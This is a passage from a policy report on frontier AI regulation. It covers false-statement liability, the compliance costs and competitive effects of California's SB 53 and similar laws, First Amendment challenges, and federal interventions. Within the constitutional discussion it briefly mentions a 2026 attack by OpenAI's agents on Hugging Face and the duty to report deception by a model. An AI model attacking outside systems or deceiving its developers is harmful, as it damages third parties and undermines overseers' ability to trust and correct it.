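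### False statements to consumers

Developers also face liability for false statements under much older laws. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency had launched its investigation that summer. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the subpoenas, which sought documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. They are requests for evidence, so they don't mean the FTC has found a violation.

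Federal law bans deceptive business practices. To prove a violation, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. SB 53's good-faith defence wouldn't protect the company, because it covers only SB 53's own ban on false statements.

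If a developer tells customers that outside experts test every model for dangerous cyber abilities, then releases three models without such tests, the FTC could argue that businesses bought the models partly because of that claim. It might have more trouble with a false claim about bioweapons, since the company could say that customers choose a model for its price and abilities. The FTC generally presumes that explicit claims matter to consumers, which would help its case.

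The FTC usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first deception, but it can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct, and violating that order can lead to large penalties. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy practices in 2012. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion, 5,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, to settle allegations that it had violated the order. A similar order could turn a developer's vague public assurance about testing into a specific legal obligation.

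### What investors can claim

Anthropic's investors gained additional legal claims when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), by the Associated Press, reported a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. People who bought in the offering can sue if the registration statement, the document a company files to sell shares to the public, contained a false or misleading statement of material fact. They don't have to prove that Anthropic knew the statement was false.

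If a false safety claim in that document cost buyers one dollar a share, they would lose $980 million across 980 million shares. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the fall in price. Buyers also have no loss to recover while the shares trade above $83, as they did in early December.

People who buy shares later can rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which also covers false statements outside the registration statement, such as those in a system card or an interview. They must also prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their loss. If Anthropic reported an outside test that never happened, and its shares dropped when the truth came out, investors who had bought in between could have a good claim.

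Investors suing under federal securities law generally can't demand a company's internal documents until a judge allows the case to proceed. They would therefore need someone else to uncover the truth first, and they often build their complaints from news reports, former employees' accounts and government investigations. Securities lawsuits can make R enormous, but they do much less to raise p.

The SEC can bring its own cases and demand documents early. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after fatal crashes. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were already subject to the rules against misleading investors when SB 53 took effect, although their AI units may be too small a part of the business for a safety problem there to move the share price. Anthropic sells little besides AI, so a safety problem would probably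 matter more to its investors.

Vague promises also help companies in investor lawsuits. American courts often dismiss claims over general statements about ethics or compliance, reasoning that no reasonable investor would rely on them. A specific statement such as "An outside laboratory tested this model in March" could support a lawsuit if it were false, while "We take safety seriously" is unlikely to support one.

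### Accuracy or silence?

This liability could persuade companies to check their statements more carefully, or to make fewer of them. Securities law often permits silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that saying nothing doesn't by itself violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, even when the missing information is important, although a half-truth still can. A lawyer might therefore advise a developer to leave a worrying experiment out of its blog, since describing only the reassuring part would be riskier.

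Disclosure duties limit developers' choice about what to publish. A large developer can't leave its risk assessments out of SB 53's transparency reports, and false-statement laws give it a reason to describe them accurately. We expect developers to write the required documents more carefully and to be less frank in the voluntary ones, which currently contain much of the best information about AI incidents.

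Companies might also stop searching their own records for incidents, but directors who allow this run some legal risk. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, who allegedly had no board-level system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people. An AI company's board could face a similar suit if it never asked about catastrophic risk. But the standard is hard for shareholders to meet, and a board that received regular but uninformative briefings would probably have a defence.

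SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should reduce the pressure on developers to stay silent. The legislature added the exemption by amendment, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer that honestly reports a test result and later finds a mistake in the test has a defence under SB 53. It has no equivalent defence if the same result appeared in the registration statement for its shares, so its lawyers may want to disclose less in that statement than in a system card.

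Lawmakers could extend this approach to facts that companies would prefer to leave out. They could require a few specific items for every model, such as the date of each promised test, who ran it and whether the company met its own threshold. They could also protect anyone who promptly reports an honest error. A developer would then have to either report these facts truthfully or lie about them, and whistleblowers protected by SB 53 would know which statements to check.

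## Do disclosure laws protect large developers from competition?

SB 53 probably does little to protect the largest developers from start-ups. Its costs seem small next to the cost of training a frontier model, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A law with a lower threshold or expensive audits could harm competition more. Research on older laws gives some reason to worry. American companies cut their investments to stay exempt from an accounting rule, and Google and Facebook gained market share relative to smaller suppliers after Europe tightened its privacy law.

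### How a rule can entrench

Some compliance costs are much the same for every company, since a developer with ten times the revenue of another doesn't need a safety framework ten times as long. These costs therefore take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose that complying with a disclosure law costs $2 million a year, mostly for lawyers and staff who write and check documents. That is 0.004 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 0.4 percent for one that takes in $500 million and has just become subject to the law.

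In this example, a start-up below the revenue threshold pays nothing, so it would have a small cost advantage over both. Under SB 53, its costs would be low but not always zero, because even a small frontier developer must publish the basic transparency report, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes.

A different problem is that a company may hold back its growth to keep an exemption. If the $500 million company makes a 20 percent profit, it earns $100 million a year. Crossing the threshold costs it $2 million, so it is worse off until its revenue reaches $510 million. That might tempt a slow-growing business to turn down a contract in December, but an AI company that doubles its revenue every year would grow from $500 million to $510 million in about ten days.

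Developers may be more tempted to stay under the computing threshold, since they decide in advance how much computing power to use. A developer could plan a model at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶ and avoid the transparency report. This would distort model design more than company size, and large developers could do it as easily as small ones.

Costs also rise when states write different rules. If ten states each required a framework in their own format, and every version after the first cost another $500,000, the $2 million bill would rise to $6.5 million. That is 1.3 percent of revenue for the company at the threshold and 0.013 percent for the giant. Tanenblatt (2026), in *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, reports that PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up, budgeted $10,000 for compliance but ended up paying more than $344,000 per deployment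 project, over twice what it spent on research and development. It later went out of business. But PerceptIn ran vehicles and didn't train frontier models, so its experience is weak evidence of what SB 53 costs. Tanenblatt also works for Dentons, a law firm that advises companies on regulation.

The three state disclosure laws are much more alike than that example suggests, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. A company still has to track different reporting deadlines and register in two states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* predicts that the amended New York law will ease compliance for companies that operate in several states. The amendment also helped start-ups that spend heavily on training before they have sold anything. The June 2025 bill would have imposed the full set of duties on them, but the amended law is based on revenue, so they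 avoid most of those duties.

A disclosure law that costs developers little can make a more expensive one easier to pass. Once a state has defined a frontier developer and given an office the job of reading its reports, legislators can add a duty with a short amendment. Illinois added yearly audits to California's model less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53. The National Law Review tells companies to expect SB 53's definitions to expand over time. A large developer might therefore support a mild law partly because it could afford the later versions more easily than its rivals. Legislators don't always make laws stricter, though. California and New York both ended up with weaker laws than the ones their legislatures first passed.

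### What does compliance cost?

No one appears to have published an estimate of the cost of complying with SB 53, the final RAISE Act or the EU's Code of Practice. Existing estimates cover earlier drafts and related rules, and most come from organizations that already supported or opposed those rules.

The most detailed cost estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted strict European rules for general-purpose models. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which was tougher than the other versions then under negotiation. The draft would have required testing with independent experts, extensive technical documents and a quality management system. The Future Society assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, mostly on San Francisco salaries, and added the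 price of an outside evaluation. It drew on interviews with AI companies and evaluators, and on what similar checks cost for cars and medical devices.

| Training operations | Total investment in the model | Estimated compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

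The Future Society called these costs negligible, which seems fair for a model at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But fixed costs favour larger models. In the same figures, investment grows 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while compliance costs grow by only about 70 percent. If a legislature extended the rules to models of 10²⁴ operations, the burden on those models, relative to investment, would be about 19 times as heavy as on models of 10²⁶.

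These figures were presented as rough estimates, and they left out the cost of anything companies already did voluntarily. They are also per model, so a developer that released six models a year would pay several times as much, though it could reuse much of the paperwork.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025), a critic of the RAISE Act, reached an estimate of a similar order of magnitude by asking several AI models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Even at $500 an hour, the highest figure comes to $1.4 million. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be, but it may equally be a sign that chatbots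 are unreliable at estimating compliance costs. His estimate also covered the bill before it was amended, a version he described as requiring regular outside audits.

Official estimates aren't obviously better. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models report to it every quarter. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of the 15 companies it thought the rule might cover. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called this far too low. The three chatbots he consulted gave estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He also cites a federal review of such paperwork estimates, in which one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

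For an established developer, the extra cost of SB 53 is probably lower than any of these totals, because its existing system cards can serve as transparency reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been writing system cards for years before the law existed. A newer company that passes $500 million in revenue without having written a framework has to write its first one, though it can copy the structure of its rivals' public frameworks.

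AI may also lower the cost of compliance. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that future AI systems will perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Drafting a transparency report from test records looks like one of the first tasks that could be automated. Automation would help small companies most, because they have the fewest people to spare for the work, but it would do less to reduce the cost of running the tests.

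On these figures, paperwork seems unlikely to keep a start-up out of frontier AI. The Future Society estimated that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations requires an investment of about €2 billion. A company that can raise that much can also cover another million or two in legal costs. Computing will get cheaper, so smaller companies may eventually train models above the threshold, but the revenue test would still exempt them from most of the duties.

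### The capture dispute

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It welcomed the exemption for smaller companies and argued that the law would prevent developers from gaining an advantage by disclosing less than their competitors. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to have the power to update the rules. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models.

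Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had mixed feelings about SB 1047, whose required tests he thought would go out of date. He preferred SB 53, partly because it treated large and small companies differently. He said Anthropic did not want to stifle competition or even be accused of it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

On 14 October, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, bends regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

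A week later, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that SB 53 exempted any company with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic itself had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups, so damaging them would make no sense. He said he would have preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

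The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 was designed to crush start-ups, because a company that wanted to burden small rivals would have little reason to propose exempting them. This answer is slightly overstated, since small frontier developers still have some duties, but those duties are light.

The argument about customers is weaker because some start-ups are Anthropic's customers and others are its competitors. Anthropic could have good reason to help a start-up that builds a legal research tool on Claude and still be glad to see one that trains its own frontier model held back.

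The exemption also doesn't rule out a subtler advantage over other large companies. If Anthropic already tests its models and writes long system cards, a law that makes everyone do so costs Anthropic little and its less careful rivals more. Anthropic more or less said this when it praised the level playing field. This is a kind of self-interest, but it isn't clearly bad for the public, because part of the law's purpose is to keep companies that spend less on safety from undercutting those that spend more.

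Other large developers didn't behave as though SB 53 would protect them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company openly backing it in October 2025. The Decoder also mentioned reports that OpenAI had used legal threats to pressure the law's supporters. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. Meta called the law a positive step only after Newsom signed it. The industry associations that wrote to the legislature complained that the bill let small developers off, which is the opposite of the concern that it would burden start-ups.

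In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI's main request was that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have reduced duplicate work for companies that had already signed one, including OpenAI, but would not have helped a start-up that had signed neither.

The investor and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic against Sacks (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) took the other side on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech". a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, require complex and costly procedures that don't meaningfully improve safety, and burden small developers even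 in other states. That may be true of some of the bills, but it fits SB 53 poorly because small developers have few duties under it.

By August 2026 the argument had moved from disclosure to licensing. Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he repeated that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow and that would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors. Anthropic disputed its critics' account of what Amodei had said. Sacks's charge is stronger against a licensing system than against SB 53, because a regulator that can refuse permission can keep a newcomer out of the market entirely, and an established company will usually know more about how to satisfy the regulator.

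Anthropic's motives for backing the law, whether selfish or sincere, don't show whether it hurts competition. Older laws offer better evidence, because researchers have had time to measure their effects.

### Small companies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, and an outside auditor to check that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission postponed these requirements several times for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million, and Congress later permanently exempted those companies from the auditor's check. Researchers could therefore compare companies just above the $75 million threshold with those just below it.

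Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, found that the rule made companies report earnings more conservatively but imposed real costs, and on balance reduced the market value of small firms. Audit fees doubled at small companies that had to comply, according to a summary of his results in Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*.

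The burden was large relative to these companies' size. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that among companies worth less than $75 million, the median audit fee in 2004 was 1.14 percent of revenue for those that filed reports on their controls and 0.79 percent for those that didn't. The difference, 0.35 percent of revenue, is close to the 0.4 percent in the $2 million example.

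The rule's costs mostly persisted, though its supporters had expected them to fall as companies got used to it. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared companies near the threshold from 2004 to 2015 and estimated that those subject to the auditor's check paid 50 percent more in audit fees. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then widened again after regulators began to examine auditors' work on internal controls more closely.

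Gao and colleagues studied what companies did to stay exempt. They compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones already subject to the rule, and subtracted the difference that existed between the two groups before the act. After the act, the exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also published more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter when the government measured their size. They became about 8.5 percentage points more likely to remain under $75 million the following year.

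*A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found similar behaviour. Companies near the threshold temporarily lowered their own market value in the quarters that determined whether they had to comply, which suggests that their managers strongly disliked the rule. Companies with powerful chief executives did this more often.

These results show that fixed costs and thresholds do entrench large companies, but they probably overstate the danger from SB 53. The typical exempt company in Gao and colleagues' sample had annual sales of about $40 million, less than a tenth of the revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin. Exempt companies were often in ordinary businesses with modest growth, so a few hundred thousand dollars in fees mattered to them. A company with $490 million in revenue and a frontier model has much more to gain by growing than they did.

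Section 404 covers a company's controls over how it records sales, pays suppliers and grants access to its software, and managers have to test those controls every year against an outside standard. Under SB 53, by contrast, a smaller developer can write a short framework with a few affordable tests. This discretion keeps the burden on smaller companies light, although it also makes the law a weak constraint on large ones.

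### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows that a law can help large companies by influencing their customers' decisions. Websites rely on outside suppliers for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors, and many of these suppliers handle personal data. Once enforcement began in May 2018, a website that shared data with a careless supplier risked a fine of up to 4 percent of its global revenue.

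Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the suppliers used by more than 27,000 popular websites around the time the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR. Within a week of the deadline, the sites had cut their use of suppliers by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The sites may have thought that a large supplier offered a better product or was less likely to get them into legal trouble.

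Most of these effects had faded by the end of 2018, when overall use of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. Advertising, which regulators had criticized most, was still 6.3 percent more concentrated, according to a 2022 version of the study by Johnson and colleagues. They note that regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have become less cautious once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. But the number of suppliers per site had also been growing for years before the law, and that growth may have resumed.

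The GDPR limits what a company may do with data that its business depends on, while SB 53 only restricts what a developer says and requires it to keep the promises it has chosen to make. Customers also face no liability under SB 53 for picking a developer with a poor framework, so they have much less reason to drop small suppliers than European websites did under the GDPR.

Purchasing rules could still have a similar effect. A bank's lawyers might decide that the bank should buy AI models only from companies with a published safety framework and a clean record of reports. The attorney general could not penalize a start-up below SB 53's revenue threshold for lacking a framework, but the start-up would have to write one anyway or lose the sale.

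### Would audits change the answer?

Audits are the requirement most likely to make a disclosure law expensive. Illinois will require them from 2028, though only for companies above the $500 million threshold, and no reliable cost estimates exist yet. If an audit cost $5 million on top of the original $2 million, the total would be 1.4 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.014 percent for one with $50 billion. At a 20 percent profit margin, the smaller company would have to grow to $535 million in revenue for the added profit to cover these costs, which would take about five weeks if its revenue doubled every year.

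The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a useful comparison because it requires every listed company to assess its own controls, but only larger ones to have an auditor check the assessment. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that lost their exemption and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. The increases then levelled off. The sample was too small to represent all companies. An audit of a frontier developer would presumably cost far more, because it requires scarce expertise and the subject is new.

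Audits can also become more demanding without a change in the law. One company director told GAO that auditors' hours spent testing controls had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The director blamed the body that oversees auditors, but its officials said that the standard hadn't changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. An Illinois auditor who fears criticism might also ask for more documents each year, which would be easier for a company with hundreds of compliance staff to handle than for one with ten.

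Exempt companies may still bear some of these costs. Diepenbrock (2018), in *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation*, reported that audit fees rose substantially even at companies outside the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement, because the law increased demand for auditors. If the largest AI developers hire most of the few qualified auditors, a start-up that wants a voluntary audit to reassure its customers may have to pay a high price or wait.

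Some start-ups will want an audit, since it can help a little-known company. Several studies that GAO reviewed found that smaller companies with reduced disclosure duties paid more to raise money, because investors knew less about them. A young AI developer with a good audit could show a hospital or a bank that its safeguards work, even without Google's reputation. This benefit depends on the audit being informative, and the accounting evidence on that is mixed. McCallen and colleagues found no sign that the auditor's check made financial reports more reliable, while GAO's interviewees mostly thought that it improved discipline and confidence.

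Illinois could remove much of the risk to competition by paying auditors from a central fund, as in the Gujarat trial, and charging developers in proportion to their revenue. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $50,000 and one with $50 billion would pay $5 million. The largest companies would cover most of the cost of auditing the smaller ones.

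## Can the state laws survive the courts and the federal government?

California's SB 53 appears to have faced no lawsuit in its first eleven months. If a developer sues, the duty to report incidents looks most likely to survive and the duty to publish risk assessments least likely, because the federal appeals court for California has blocked parts of three other state laws that made companies write about risks or contested opinions. Congress is a bigger threat than the courts because it could override all the state laws at once. Two draft bills from 2026 would do so, although both would also create federal duties, and neither appears to have passed.

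### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, and it protects companies too. How much a state must prove depends partly on whether the speech is commercial, which roughly means that it proposes a sale or describes the terms of one.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Purely factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a substantial public interest, without an undue burden |
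| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech, when the law dictates its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |

*Zauderer* concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such ads to disclose those costs, reasoning that a business has little interest in withholding plain facts about its own services.

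In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic.

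The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny to a transparency law in 2024. The law, AB 587, made large social media companies report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and handled six kinds of content, including hate speech and disinformation. A lower court had applied a more lenient test because the law only required companies to describe their existing policies.

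In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) rejected that reasoning for the Ninth Circuit. He reasoned that a company explaining whether it treats posts about election fraud as misinformation is giving an opinion on a political question, and that putting the opinion in a company policy doesn't by itself make it commercial speech. He also asked "transparency into what?" in reply to California's argument that the law was only a transparency measure.

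The court blocked the required reports on those six categories. It left open whether California could require companies to describe how they enforce their rules in general, without mentioning particular kinds of content. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, contrasted the decision with signals from the Supreme Court that all compelled corporate speech should count as commercial. If the Supreme Court took that view, disclosure laws would be easier to defend.

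### Would SB 53's duties pass?

A safety framework mostly describes a company's own procedures. Requiring one resembles requiring a company to describe its rules in general terms, an issue the Ninth Circuit left undecided. California would argue that the framework discloses facts about a product's safety. A developer could reply that the law makes it discuss "catastrophic risk" on the legislature's terms, even if it considers such risks exaggerated. The Ninth Circuit objected to AB 587 partly because companies had to recast their practices "in language prescribed by the State".

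California seems to have the better argument. A social media company's rules on hate speech determine which political views its users can read, while a procedure for refusing requests about nerve agents involves no political view. But California could still lose, because people now disagree along political lines about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to the duty to follow a framework than to the duty to publish one, because the duty to follow it regulates conduct. If a court blocked only the duty to publish, a developer might still have to write a framework and comply with it. The attorney general could then enforce a framework that watchdog groups and journalists had never seen.

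The transparency report is harder to defend because it must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. Anyone with the test record can check that the safeguards blocked 470 of 500 requests, but whether the remaining risk is low is a matter of opinion. In August 2024, as AEI recounts, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online platforms report on the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful material. The judges objected that the state was making companies give opinions about harm and enlisting them to restrict lawful speech.

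Unlike that law, SB 53 mainly concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer might still argue that a model's answers are speech too, so assessing their dangers raises the same problem. That argument would be weaker for a model that breaks into a computer network than for one that answers a question about chemistry.

A dispute over climate disclosure raises the same distinction between facts and opinions. California's SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, while SB 261 requires them to report their financial risks from climate change. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 during an appeal, but not SB 253. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the court gave no reasons, so it may not have thought the challengers were likely to win. At a hearing in January 2026, though, the judges explored the difference between standardised data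 and narrative that depends on a company's judgement, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*.

A legislature that worried about this could require a table of test results and leave the company's conclusions out.

The duty to report incidents looks the strongest of the three. It requires only a short account of an event, and companies in many industries already have to tell regulators about accidents. *Zauderer* fits awkwardly because customers don't read confidential reports, but the state has an obvious interest in learning about an emergency. The state would also struggle to find a less restrictive way to learn about events on a company's own servers.

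Confidentiality alone wouldn't save the duty, because the reports on risks to children that the court blocked were also confidential. The duty to report deception by a model is the most open to challenge, since the developer has to judge whether an episode "materially increased" catastrophic risk. California could reduce that problem by letting a company report the facts without agreeing that the episode met that standard.

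Challengers could also cite *NIFLA*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a second notice, for unlicensed pregnancy centres, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical harm. They could argue that AI catastrophes on the scale SB 53 describes are hypothetical too. California could answer with the events of 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, though the legislature didn't have this evidence when it passed the law.

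A court could strike down one duty and leave the others in force. In the AB 587 case, the Ninth Circuit told the lower court to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without the blocked reports. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so judges there could reach different results on nearly identical statutes.

### xAI's suit over training data

The closest thing to a test case is xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. xAI filed the suit at the end of December 2025, just before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the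 law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, includes extracts from the decision. Bernal found that the law probably concerns commercial speech, because it gives people information that helps them choose between AI models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

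Bernal then applied the *Central Hudson* test. He suggested that the summaries might well be factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood. Further evidence might show that the summaries do little for consumers or that the law requires more than necessary.

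The decision didn't end the case (PPC Land, 2026). In May, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, sided with California and argued that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. The appeal appears to be undecided, and AB 2013 remains in force.

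Bernal's reasoning helps SB 53 only in part. He treated AB 2013 as commercial because it informs customers, but few customers choose an AI model by its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a court might be less willing to call SB 53's reports commercial speech. But preventing mass deaths is a much stronger interest than helping people choose products, which gives SB 53 a better chance of surviving a strict test. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets, so the main complaint in xAI's case would be weaker against it.

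Perhaps no one has sued over SB 53 because the law isn't worth fighting. The largest developers already published most of what it requires, and a company that sued would have to explain why it wanted to tell the public less about safety. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027, so challenges to them may still come. In November a coalition of consumer and online safety groups sued for stricter limits, asking a court to halt further development by five leading AI companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

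### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026. Commerce was to look for laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, so SB 53 was an obvious candidate for the list. States with laws on the list could also lose some of their federal broadband money.

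The order doesn't suspend any state law. A president can't displace state law by announcing a policy, because that power has to come from the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* sets out the steps: Commerce refers a law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. Developers have to comply with the state law until the injunction is granted.

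The Attorney General's memorandum on the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), is dated 9 January. The Justice Department's first known court action came in April, when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. The law firm Proskauer wrote that this appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that Colorado's law was the only one the order named, and that the department hadn't said whether the lawsuit was part of the task force's work.

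Colorado's law requires companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and the Justice Department argues that this violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies treat people differently based on race and sex. SB 53 has no such rule, so a victory over Colorado would do little to help the government's case against California.

The task force could instead argue that SB 53 interferes with commerce between states, one of the grounds the order suggests. That argument would be difficult to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Most of the affected farms were in other states, and the ban burdened them far more than SB 53 burdens an AI developer outside California. SB 53 also treats developers the same wherever they are based.

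The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A valid federal rule could do that without a new act of Congress. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications such as telephone and broadcasting, and a court might well find that that power doesn't extend to how companies train AI models.

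### Federal controls on Anthropic's models

One federal department attacked state AI laws as too burdensome, while another went much further than any of those laws. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the order expressly barred officials from turning this into mandatory licensing.

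On 12 June, the Commerce Department put Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public and restored them on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that critics thought the controls amounted to licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) adds that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

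American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if both people are in California. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people can't easily sort them by nationality, which may be why restrictions on foreigners also cut off Americans' access to the models. An earlier Lawfare article describes the restrictions as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

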